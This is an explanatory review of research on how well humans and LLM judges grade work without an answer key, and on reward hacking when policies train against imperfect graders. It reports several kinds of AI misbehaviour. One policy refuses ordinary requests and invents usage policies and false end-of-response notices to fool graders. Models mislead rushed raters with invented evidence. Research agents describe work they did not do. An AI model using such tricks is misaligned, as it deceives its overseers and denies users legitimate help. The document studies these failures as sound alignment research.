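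In a German mock exam, 15 or 16 people graded each of 15 scripts using a model solution but no points scheme. The highest and lowest grades for a script were 6.47 points apart on average, on an 18-point scale. That range is wide partly because so many people graded each script. If the grades followed a bell curve, two graders picked at random would typically differ by about two points. Detailed rubrics written for the task bring graders closer together, but some graders remain stricter than others, and graders still interpret the same criteria differently.

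Research proposals are harder to judge, because nobody knows yet how the research would turn out. For *TASTE*, a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field to score 135 proposals from 1 to 5. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the proposals in answer to 45 research questions, and four researchers scored the proposals for each question. Their first, independent preferences matched those of their colleagues only 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

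The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each revised preference with those of the two researchers in the other pair. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49% overall. But agreement was 68% among preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after the discussion, and 83% when that researcher had also scored the two proposals at least two points apart, though fewer than 20 comparisons met both conditions.

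Recordings of the discussions show that about a third of the disagreements arose because a researcher had misread the proposal, the text confused both readers, or one of them did not know of relevant earlier work. More time and care could remove most of these. Another 44% arose because the researchers expected a technique to perform differently, or weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. A grader trained on such preferences will learn individual experts' expectations and priorities along with whatever skill the experts share.

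### Raters under time pressure

Even when a question has a right answer, people can miss it if they have too little time. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes this worse. They used two tasks with known answers so they could count the raters' mistakes. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a given problem.

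The researchers trained small models, with about 7 billion parameters, using three imperfect graders. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on general preferences collected by a public chatbot comparison site. For the programming task, the grader gave full marks to any program that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people check programs with a few simple tests. The researchers then hired 35 people for the reading task and 10 engineering and computer science students for the programming task. Participants had three minutes to judge an argument or ten to judge a program, and earned more for correct verdicts.

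| Task and training grader | Raters' verdicts that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In a study by Wen and colleagues, raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more answers after training, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The trained reading model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence for them. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow and that passed the raters' own tests despite being wrong. The imperfect graders were the likely cause, because models rewarded directly for correctness became more accurate and misled people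 far less.

The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. Raters with three minutes had to rely heavily on the argument. The error rates therefore apply to rushed raters and probably overstate how often experts with enough time would be wrong.

In a later reanalysis, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found a more serious problem in the original code, which cut the passages so short that the model could not have worked out the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. The reward models did not see the passage at all. A policy trained this way cannot learn to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound convincing. When they reran the original set-up, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

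Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer policy that could read long texts, and the full passage for both policy and grader. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer policy, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from restoring the missing text. They had enough compute to repeat only one of the three settings, and they did not repeat the tests with human raters. In the programming task, the code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. The original study's first author defended withholding the passage from the reward model as part of the design, since human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either.

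The original experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but it is still good evidence about the raters. With the same time limit, the same people made many more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's, so an agreement rate measured on one set of answers may not hold for another.

### Models judging research and argument

In Baig and colleagues' TASTE benchmark, a model reads two proposals and predicts which one a researcher preferred. The benchmark has 92 pairs, limited to cases where the researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart and was strongly confident in the preference after discussion. Other researchers' scores agree with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time.

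Claude Fable 5 judged 60% of the 92 pairs correctly, the best result among 19 models released up to August 2026. Guessing would produce a score between about 40% and 60% on that many pairs. The other 18 models fell within this range and Fable 5 was just above it, but the best of 19 guessers could easily do as well by luck. However, Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning setting to 60% at the highest, and it showed a similar rise when it scored proposals one at a time. This makes it more likely that the model has a small but real ability to judge them.

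Some of the models' errors have identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Examples of researchers' past preferences helped some models but not others. The models' explanations suggest they often used the examples to learn which techniques a particular researcher liked.

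The pairs were also unusually hard for a model to judge. Opus 4.6 had filtered the proposals in several rounds before any researcher saw them, keeping the ones it judged best. That probably removed many of the differences that a similar model could see. Outputs from a policy late in training are much the same, because the policy has already learned to avoid the faults its grader detects. TASTE may therefore measure the limits of a model's judgment better than it measures how well the model would judge a mix of good and bad proposals.

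Models do better at judging arguments. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) collects short texts that take a position on a question in philosophy, decision theory or AI safety, together with critiques of each. Its premise is that experts can often agree on whether an objection to utilitarianism is good, even though nobody can settle whether utilitarianism is true. Experts rate each critique on its correctness, clarity, how central its target is to the position and how successfully it attacks that target, then give an overall mark. Rating a short critique takes them 5 to 15 minutes.

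One of the positions claims to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts. It argues that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and that Bertie therefore ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique overall marks of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, because the premise only reports what somebody believes. They gave top or near-top marks to a critique that found the hidden moral claim in the second premise. Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9 for strength and full marks for correctness, on the grounds that it exposed a well-known fallacy. The critique resembles a standard objection, and the model did not check whether the objection applied. Cooper and colleagues say this is typical of models' failures on the dataset, and that showing a model worked examples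 prevents some of them.

The dataset, now called LMCA, has grown to 560 positions and 1,461 critiques. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports each model's score as 100 times the correlation between its overall marks and the experts' average. Because experts disagree, even an ideal judge would score about 85. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, wrote in August that the best models were still well below 85 and might start to approach it in about a year. Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, extends the trend since 2023 and expects models to match experts in the first half of 2028.

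This steady rise is evidence that models can improve at judging work without an answer key. However, a score on LMCA can overstate a judge's skill. In the 2025 version, critiques written by models were mostly weak and long critiques written by the researchers were almost always strong, so a judge could score well by recognising the style. One researcher, Emery Cooper, also rated nearly every critique, so a high score partly reflects agreement with one person's standards. A subset of about 50 critiques, each with four to six independent raters, partly guards against this.

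The contrast with TASTE has several likely explanations. LMCA includes many plainly good and plainly bad critiques, and this wide spread of quality makes a high correlation easier to reach. Most of what a judge needs to assess a critique is also in the text, whereas the value of a research proposal depends on experiments that nobody has run. Some of the ability may also be hard to bring out by prompting. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a follow-up to LMCA, found that simple fine-tuning can bring it out.

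### Human drafts and AI drafts

A judge may also prefer writing that resembles its own. In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 105 people with experience writing AI research papers to compare pairs of literature reviews on topics they knew, shown side by side without saying who or what had written them. The human draft won 77% of the 904 human-AI comparisons that produced a winner.

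The team then gave 500 of the comparisons to an LLM judge, Qwen3-235B, and converted both sets of verdicts into chess-style ratings. For overall usefulness, human drafts scored 1,669 based on the experts' verdicts, and the best AI system, GPT-5.2, scored 1,449. Based on the judge's verdicts, human drafts scored 310 and GPT-5.2 scored 2,490. On the usual chess scale, these ratings imply that the experts would prefer the human draft to GPT-5.2's about 78% of the time and that the judge almost never would.

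The judge was much better at comparing AI systems with one another. If we leave out the human drafts and rank the nine AI systems by the published ratings, the judge's order differs from the experts' by only two swaps of adjacent systems, a rank correlation of 0.97. The judge's worst error was therefore specific to human writing, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that it scored the fluency typical of models as quality.

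On individual pairs, the judge was less reliable, and its errors were not random. The team also measured how often two experts agreed and how often Qwen3-235B agreed with a second LLM judge, DeepSeek-V3.2:

| Question about the two drafts | Judge and expert agree | Two experts agree | Two judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which covers the literature better? | 59% | 83% | 78% |
| Which supports its claims better? | 55% | 56% | 75% |
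| Which has the better structure? | 60% | 64% | 75% |
| Which suggests better research? | 62% | 56% | 74% |
| Which is more useful overall? | 61% | 86% | 75% |

On every question, the two judges agreed with each other far more often than Qwen3-235B agreed with the experts, so the judges apparently share standards that the experts don't. The experts barely agreed among themselves on research suggestions and support for claims, so Qwen3-235B's low agreement with them there is weak evidence about its skill. It failed most clearly on overall usefulness, where the experts agreed with each other 86% of the time.

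A blogger who drafts essays with Claude found a similar gap on a smaller scale. The blogger ranked human-written passages against a model's rewrites blind and preferred the human text in 90% of cases, while an LLM judge preferred it in 5%. This is one reader's taste, and other readers or judges might differ. Reversing the judge's verdicts would not help, since the draft it ranks lowest may be a broken one. The blogger got better results from a set of critics, each looking for one kind of fault, and a mechanical count of stock phrases. After several rounds of revision with these, the blogger chose the model's paragraphs about as often as the human originals in a blind test of 40.

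Judges can improve when given more context. When Zhao and colleagues showed Qwen3-235B similar comparisons that experts had already decided and examples of research gaps from human drafts, the correlation between its ranking and the experts' rose from 0.47 to 0.79. The model could apply standards closer to the experts', but did not do so by default.

The evidence on legal answers supports the same conclusion. Nagl concludes that a task-specific rubric improves an LLM judge's agreement with human graders more than anything else does. Comparing answers in pairs can also work well: when attorneys had ranked answers written at three levels of quality, a judge that compared them in pairs reproduced the attorneys' ranking better than one that scored them against a rubric. But studies of legal grading measure agreement in different ways and rarely report how much the human graders agreed with each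 other, so their figures are hard to compare.

German examination law forbids an examiner to mark a defensible, well-argued solution as wrong merely because it departs from the model answer. Nagl found no study that had tested whether automatic graders follow this rule. An automatic grader that breaks it could still agree closely with human graders on ordinary exam scripts, because most students' solutions resemble the model answer. If it were used in training, it would penalise a policy for finding a sound argument that the rubric's author had not thought of.

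### Why judges and policies share mistakes

A judge cannot correct a mistake that it would also make. To measure how often this happens, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from an existing measure of how far two models err on the same questions:

shared error = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

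Here two models "agree" on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Suppose each answers 80 questions out of 100 correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right on 64 and both wrong on 4, so the agreement expected by chance is 68%. If they actually agree on 92, the measure is (0.92 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.75, and 16 of each model's 20 mistakes are on questions the other also gets wrong. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for each model's confidence.

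They then had nine judges mark up to 39 other models' free-form answers to several thousand hard exam questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Part of this is legitimate, because more accurate models tend to resemble a good judge more closely. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, and it was generally weaker for larger judges. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on a multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%.

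Earlier studies had found that judges favour their own outputs, so developers often use a different model as the judge. These results show that this is not enough if the other model makes the same mistakes. The bias can arise because the judge marks answers by whether they match its own, even without a preference for a familiar style.

Shared training data is a likely cause. Developers train most models on much of the same public text, and many also train on the outputs of other models. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so a stronger judge from another developer may share more of a strong policy's mistakes than a weaker judge would. They measured this on questions with known answers, and the overlap could be larger or smaller for legal argument or prose. In the same study, strong models trained on a weaker model's labels gained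 more when the two made different mistakes. This suggests developers should look for judges that make different mistakes from the policy, as well as judges that are accurate.

Models can also judge their own work too leniently. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine AI agents carry out and write up research projects that scientists had proposed. If an agent stopped before it judged its paper complete, the team restarted it, up to five times. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed a check for honesty, most often because they described work the agent had not done or gave figures that conflicted with its own records. Lee and colleagues list lenient self-checking among the causes.

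Their own grading is open to a similar doubt, because GPT-6 Astra was both the judge that applied the scientists' conditions and the agent that passed the honesty check most often, on 11 of 15 papers. An older OpenAI model came second with 6. GPT-6 Astra may well have been the most honest agent, and checking a paper against its records leaves less room for favouritism than judging its quality. A judge from another developer would help show whether favouritism affected the result.

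### Recognising a fact and stating it

A model can sometimes recognise a correct answer that it could not have given, so shared ignorance is only one possibility. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) traced how this happens with simple facts. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on sentences stating them. At each stage, they asked a model to supply the fact and, separately, to say whether a proposed answer was right.

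All the models learned to recognise the invented facts before they could state them. For a time, a model could reliably tell the right cure from a wrong one but almost never name it. This difference usually disappeared with more training. It returned when the team then trained the models on unrelated facts, because the models forgot how to state the invented facts much faster than how to recognise them.

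Large commercial models showed the same pattern. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 models about American share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither state nor recognise the answer for the most obscure facts. They could recognise but not state it for better-known facts, and could do both for the best-known.

This can be reconciled with the finding by Song and colleagues that models gain almost nothing from filtering their own answers to trivia questions, because the candidate answers come from different sources. A model that cannot state a fact will rarely include it among its own attempts, so it seldom has the chance to recognise it. A grader marking another model's answers may well be shown the right one. A separate grader can therefore help with facts even when it could not have answered the question itself,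 provided that it has seen enough about the subject to recognise the answer.

Davidson and colleagues also found that when they retrained their models on a new version of a fact, the models stated the new version but still accepted the old one. This matters in law and medicine, where the right answer changes. A model grading legal work, for example, might accept both a repealed statute and its replacement. The training sentences never said that the old fact was wrong, and real documents often leave that out too.

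These results concern single facts with one correct answer. Davidson and colleagues distinguish the factual gap from a computational gap, as when a puzzle is easier to check than to solve, and an aesthetic gap, as when a reader can recognise fine prose but not write it. They did not measure the aesthetic gap, which is the most relevant to fiction and the hardest to measure objectively.

### From agreement rates to training

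An agreement rate is easier to interpret once we allow for disagreement among the experts. Suppose there is a best verdict on each pair, and each expert independently reaches it with probability p. Two experts then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

Experts on TASTE agree 77% of the time, which implies that each one reaches the best verdict about 87% of the time. On the same assumption, a judge that matches the experts' choices 60% of the time reaches the best verdict about 64% of the time. For InstructGPT, the raters' 73% agreement implies a figure of about 84% for each rater, and the reward model's 72% accuracy implies about 82%. InstructGPT's reward model was therefore almost as good as a single rater, while the best model on TASTE was far behind a single researcher. The calculation treats any bias that the experts share as correct, and it assumes that a best verdict exists, which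 is doubtful when experts disagree about priorities.

A judge that is right 64% of the time could still be useful in training if its errors were random. Over 100 comparisons that depend on the same quality, there would be a more than 99% chance that most of its verdicts were correct. Systematic errors do not average out, so developers need to know which pairs a judge gets wrong as well as how many.

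Anyone training a model with a grader also needs to test the grader on the kind of pairs it will compare in training. In GRPO, the grader compares several answers by one policy to one prompt. A preference for AI drafts over human ones does no direct harm in this case, because every answer comes from a model, but it may still discourage the policy from writing in a more human way. The closest pairs in TASTE are the 18 in which Opus 4.6 wrote both proposals for the same question. Models did worse on these than on pairs from different questions, and hiding the question raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points. Eighteen pairs are too few for a firm estimate. LitReview Arena and LMCA can't provide one either, because LitReview Arena compares drafts from different systems and LMCA uses critiques by many authors.

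## Training runs scored by a stronger, hidden grader

Fixed sets of answers leave out the main complication of training, which is that the policy's answers change in response to the grader. To see whether a grader's errors hold a policy back, researchers have to train the policy and measure whether it improved. Without an answer key, that would normally mean paying people to read thousands of answers from many stages of training. Several teams have avoided this expense by using a strong model instead of people.

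Their experiments follow four steps:

1. A strong model, the *reference grader*, labels a large set of answers, and the researchers treat its verdicts as the truth.
2. A weaker model learns to predict those labels and becomes the training grader.
3. The policy trains against the weaker grader and never receives a score from the reference grader.
4. At intervals, the reference grader scores the policy's latest answers.

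The policy is improving by the reference grader's standard if both scores rise. If the training grader's score keeps rising while the reference grader's score falls, the policy is exploiting differences between the two graders.

### The shape of over-optimisation

Later studies take this design from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The paper's reference grader was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The training graders were reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and the main policy had 1.2 billion.

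Each reward model was used in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, an unchanged policy writes n answers to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, PPO updates the policy using the reward model's scores. With both methods, the reference grader's score rose at first and later fell.

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n. The following curves fitted the reference grader's scores well:

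best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

The gain is measured in standard deviations of the reference grader's score. The constant α is how quickly quality improves with distance, and β is how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero, which is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

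If α is 1 and β is 0.5 in a reinforcement learning run, the gain peaks at 1.36, at a KL divergence of 7.4, and returns to zero at a KL divergence of about 55. If a better reward model lowers β to 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.79, at a KL divergence of 20. Gao and colleagues found that when they enlarged the reward model in reinforcement learning, α barely changed while β fell steadily, so the peak came later and was higher.

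The team chose the form of the best-of-n curve from experiments with n up to 1,000, and the curve predicted the result of a later experiment with n up to 60,000.

In one of their examples of this decline, the prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A reward model with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge" from 10 answers. When choosing from 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado. The reward model scored that sentence far higher than "A sponge", while the reference grader scored it far lower.

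Random noise in the reward model's scores cannot explain such a decline. If each score were the true quality plus independent noise with the same spread, and both were normally distributed, half of any gain in score would be a real gain in quality, however large the gain. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to systematic errors that the reward model makes on answers unlike those it was trained on.

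More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons helped substantially, but repeating the same comparisons four times made no difference.

The KL penalty kept the policy closer to its starting point, much as ending the training earlier would, but did not raise the peak score from the hidden grader. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

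These curves are evidence that a fixed grader limits how long a policy can usefully train against it, but not that it limits how capable the policy can become. The reward model with 12 million parameters improved a policy a hundred times its size before quality began to fall. But that reward model was trained on labels from a model larger than the policy, so the experiment does not show how far a policy can improve without labels from a stronger model.

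*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found, using GPT-4's judgments as the reference, that the curve that fits reinforcement learning runs also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The decline therefore does not depend on having a separate reward model that the policy can exploit.

### How far more comparisons help

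Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one and tested it with a 70-billion-parameter reference grader. Let M be the number of comparisons, K the KL divergence that the policy may use, σ the spread of quality among answers, and p the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Then

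gain ≤ σ √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The second term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so they cannot identify anything better than the best of those 2M. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of a large sample lies only slightly further above the average than the best of a small one. With p equal to 1, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations, and a million allow 5.4. The formula also suggests that K, which measures how far the policy is allowed to move, should grow with the logarithm of M, because any further movement exploits the grader's errors.

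The proof assumes that knowing the quality of one answer doesn't help predict the quality of another, whereas a real reward model learns features that many answers share. The rule still fitted the experiments well, accounting for 99% of the variation in the smallest grader's best gain as the number of comparisons rose from 600 to 300,000. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but growth in proportion to M or to its square root fitted much worse. Aouad and colleagues only tested selecting and reweighting answers that a fixed policy had already written. If the rule also holds for reinforcement learning, buying more expert comparisons of the same kind will bring rapidly diminishing returns.

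### Graders that reason before they mark

The graders in these experiments gave a score without reasoning. Liu and colleagues tested whether a grader is safer to train against if it reasons before scoring. Their reference grader was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, at its highest reasoning effort. It gave scores from 0 to 9 for about 164,000 answers to a broad mix of user requests.

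The training graders were Qwen3 models. The non-reasoning graders had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and learned to output the mark directly. The reasoning graders had up to 8 billion parameters and first learned to imitate the reference grader's written reasoning and marks. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for marks close to the reference grader's. This second stage mostly fixed their formatting. Before it, 5% to 10% of their outputs were malformed, for example by repeating endlessly.

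Liu and colleagues then trained three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) on about 117,000 other requests for up to 1,200 steps. The reference grader scored the policies' answers to 1,000 requests not used in training.

Every policy trained against a non-reasoning grader eventually showed severe reward hacking. Most reached the maximum mark of 9 from their training grader, while their marks from the reference grader collapsed. As in the older experiments, larger graders delayed the collapse and allowed a higher peak before it. But even the grader with 14 billion parameters did not prevent it, and neither did KL penalties of four strengths.

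With the reasoning graders of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the policies' marks from the reference grader rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then climbed quickly to a high level and did not fall. The researchers inspected more than 100 of the Llama policy's answers and found that it consistently got high marks by refusing the request and inventing a usage policy to justify the refusal. When asked for an essay of at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful, it replied that platform policy forbade it to write text of any kind. It then added a line marking the end of the response, praised the refusal as correct, and wrote out a usage policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for. The reference grader treated the invented policy as real and gave the answer a 9.

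The graders' instructions already said that answers designed to win high marks should be rated very poor. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times to target this trick, but gpt-oss-120b still did not detect it.

The trick also worked on a judge outside the experiment. In the Arena-Hard benchmark, a judge compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the Llama policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing set, above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and Gemini 2.5 (85.2%). It scored 39.1% on a set of difficult technical prompts. The two Qwen policies scored lower on the benchmark, perhaps because they started from different models.

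A policy with 8 billion parameters had therefore found a flaw in two much stronger models. It did this by trial and error, without needing to understand them. By step 1,100, it had written more than a million answers, and training had reinforced whichever ones scored best. Even a weak policy can find a flaw this way if it makes enough attempts, because only one of them has to fool the grader.

In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate a grader, and warned that the curves might no longer hold once models could. In this experiment, the reference grader's score never began to decline, so a developer watching for the usual peak would have concluded that training was going well.

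### Which graders held up

Liu and colleagues varied the graders to find out what made the difference. They measured each grader's agreement with the reference grader on 738 separate examples, using a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Training grader | Agreement | Policies' marks from the reference grader |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Collapse |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Collapse |
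| 4B, imitates the reference's reasoning | 85.9 | Reach a high level |
| 8B, imitates the reference's reasoning | 89.3 | Reach a high level |
| 4B, develops its own reasoning | 85.1 | Collapse |
| 8B, develops its own reasoning | 86.0 | Collapse |
| 8B, imitates medium-effort reasoning | 86.0 | Better than low effort, worse than high |
| 8B, imitates low-effort reasoning | 79.9 | More severe reward hacking |

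The graders that developed their own reasoning had learned only from whether their marks were close to the reference grader's. They never saw how the reference grader arrived at a mark, and policies trained against them hacked the reward much as if the graders had not reasoned at all. Rubrics did not help either. The reference grader wrote a separate rubric for each request, which improved the 14-billion-parameter grader's agreement but did not stop the collapse. (Rubrics also bring failures of their own, which medical and scientific training runs show more clearly.)

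The amount of reasoning the grader did also mattered. The low-effort grader wrote about 43 tokens before each mark, the medium-effort one about 200 and the high-effort one about 980. A reasoning grader with only 1.7 billion parameters led to a higher peak score than one without reasoning, but the policies trained with it still declined afterwards.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a grader benefits from learning the process of judging as well as the outcome. Their finding about the invented usage policies suggests a less encouraging explanation. By imitating the reference grader's reasoning, the small graders may have acquired its flaws along with its standards, so answers that wrongly scored well with one also scored well with the other. The remaining graders had different flaws, which the reference grader could detect when a policy exploited them. If so, the reasoning graders were better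 copies of the reference grader, but the policies trained against them were not necessarily better at the task.

The results followed the same pattern when the grader compared answers instead of marking them one at a time. It compared every answer in a GRPO group with every other, and each answer's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. Training took about six times as long, so the team ran it only with Llama as the policy and 8-billion-parameter graders. The policy trained with a grader that didn't reason hacked the reward again. The one trained with a reasoning grader scored 90.8% on Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts and 86.2% on its difficult prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 on both. Without the benchmark's adjustment for style, it scored 99.2% and 97.2%, the best results on both lists.

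This policy had also learned to deceive, inserting false end-of-file notices and extra requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's requirements and penalised the other model for ignoring them.

### Why agreement is a poor guide

The table shows that choosing a grader by its test score is risky. The 14-billion-parameter grader without reasoning agreed with the reference grader more often than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning grader did, yet only the policies trained against the 14-billion-parameter grader collapsed. Training against three graders with agreement of about 86 led to a different outcome for each.

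*R-Align* (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy separately with two graders that had similar scores on three standard benchmarks. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on a range of outside tests while the other collapsed. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) likewise found that a grader's accuracy before training poorly predicted whether a policy would exploit it.

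In creative writing, the ranking of graders can even reverse. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the reference grader, using pairs of Reddit stories ranked by readers' votes. They then trained smaller Qwen3 graders on its verdicts, some to give only an answer and others to reason first. The policy repeatedly wrote two stories, one of the smaller graders chose between them, and training made the chosen story more likely relative to the other.

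At every size, reasoning graders matched the reference grader on a fixed set of stories more often than answer-only graders did. But in seven of eight matched pairs of training runs, the answer-only grader produced the policy with the higher peak rating. The average difference was 126 points on a chess-style scale, which would normally mean winning about two comparisons in three. In five of the eight pairs, the difference was clearly larger than the noise in the ratings. An earlier version of one reasoning grader, which matched the reference grader 79% of the time, also trained a better policy than a later version that matched it 82% of the time.

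This appears to contradict the advantage that Liu and colleagues found for reasoning graders, but the two studies trained those graders differently. Raychev and colleagues trained theirs only on whether their verdicts were right. Liu and colleagues also had graders that were trained this way and developed their own reasoning, and those failed too. The reference grader for stories gave its verdicts without reasoning, whereas the other study's, gpt-oss-120b, reasoned at length. In both studies, the graders that did best had learned to judge in the same way as the reference grader. Raychev and colleagues suggest that part of the advantage may have come from preferences the graders shared with the reference grader, but they did not test this.

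A grader's accuracy counts every wrong ordering of two answers equally, but *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some wrong orderings do no harm in training or even help. Weighting errors by the harm they do usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than accuracy did, but the prediction could still be weak.

How finely a grader distinguishes between answers also matters, as the work on reward variance showed. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and scientific questions and used gpt-oss-120b to score the results. When their stronger training grader rated each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of true or false, its verdicts became less accurate, but the policies scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, mostly by small amounts. The finer ratings produced fewer ties, which give GRPO no basis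 for favoring one answer over another.

Most importantly, a fixed test set does not reflect how a policy changes during training. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, predicts well how a reward model will choose among answers from an unchanged policy, but it describes a high score as necessary, not sufficient, for reinforcement learning. A grader with low accuracy is therefore a bad choice, but only a trial run shows which accurate graders will remain reliable as the policy changes.

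### When the reference grader is wrong

Apart from the inspection of individual answers, all the results so far depend on treating a model's verdicts as the truth. Gao and colleagues point out that their design leaves out any difference between the labels and what people want. In one small example, the reward model picked a long-winded sentence about potholes from 30,000 answers to their riddle about the sponge, and the reference grader scored it above "A sponge".

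Such an error can make a policy look better than it is, as it did with the invented usage policies, or it can hide real progress. If a policy's answers became better than gpt-oss-120b could recognise, the experiment would show no improvement. The design can test whether a policy exceeds its training grader but not whether it exceeds the strongest grader available, which is the case that matters most for the strong form of the bottleneck claim.

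A second judge offers some protection against mistaking the reference grader's preferences for quality. Raychev and colleagues showed 80 pairs of stories from their trained policies to a much larger Qwen3 model, which preferred the policies trained by answer-only graders 42 times. That is no better than chance, so the advantage they had measured may reflect their reference grader's preferences. In one of these runs, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated version of the policy began with the same line. Anyone reading more than one of these stories would have noticed the repetition, but the reference grader compared stories only in pairs.

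The judge should preferably come from another developer. GPT-4.1 was a weak check on gpt-oss-120b because OpenAI made both. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) used two reference reward models from one series and compared their verdicts with those of outside judges from Google and Anthropic. The two reference models agreed with each other on 91% of pairs, and the outside judges agreed with them on 85% to 87%. This is reassuring about ordinary answers but less so about answers late in training, since the invented usage policies fooled judges that agree well on ordinary ones.

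An answer key removes the doubt altogether, at the price of a task that does not really need a judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics. The graders, up to 16 times larger than the policy, saw each problem and solution but not the correct answer, which Wang kept to measure the result. Across 12 pairings of policy and grader, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points, and in most it had fallen by the end. The graders' approval rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. These are some of the results for the smaller policy:

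| Training grader | Answers the grader accepts, before and after | Answers that are right, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

The smaller policy made no clear progress even when Wang rewarded it directly for correct answers, so its own limits or the short training may explain why its accuracy stayed flat under the best grader. The larger policy gained about 5 percentage points from the same direct reward, a gain it had not made with any of the graders.

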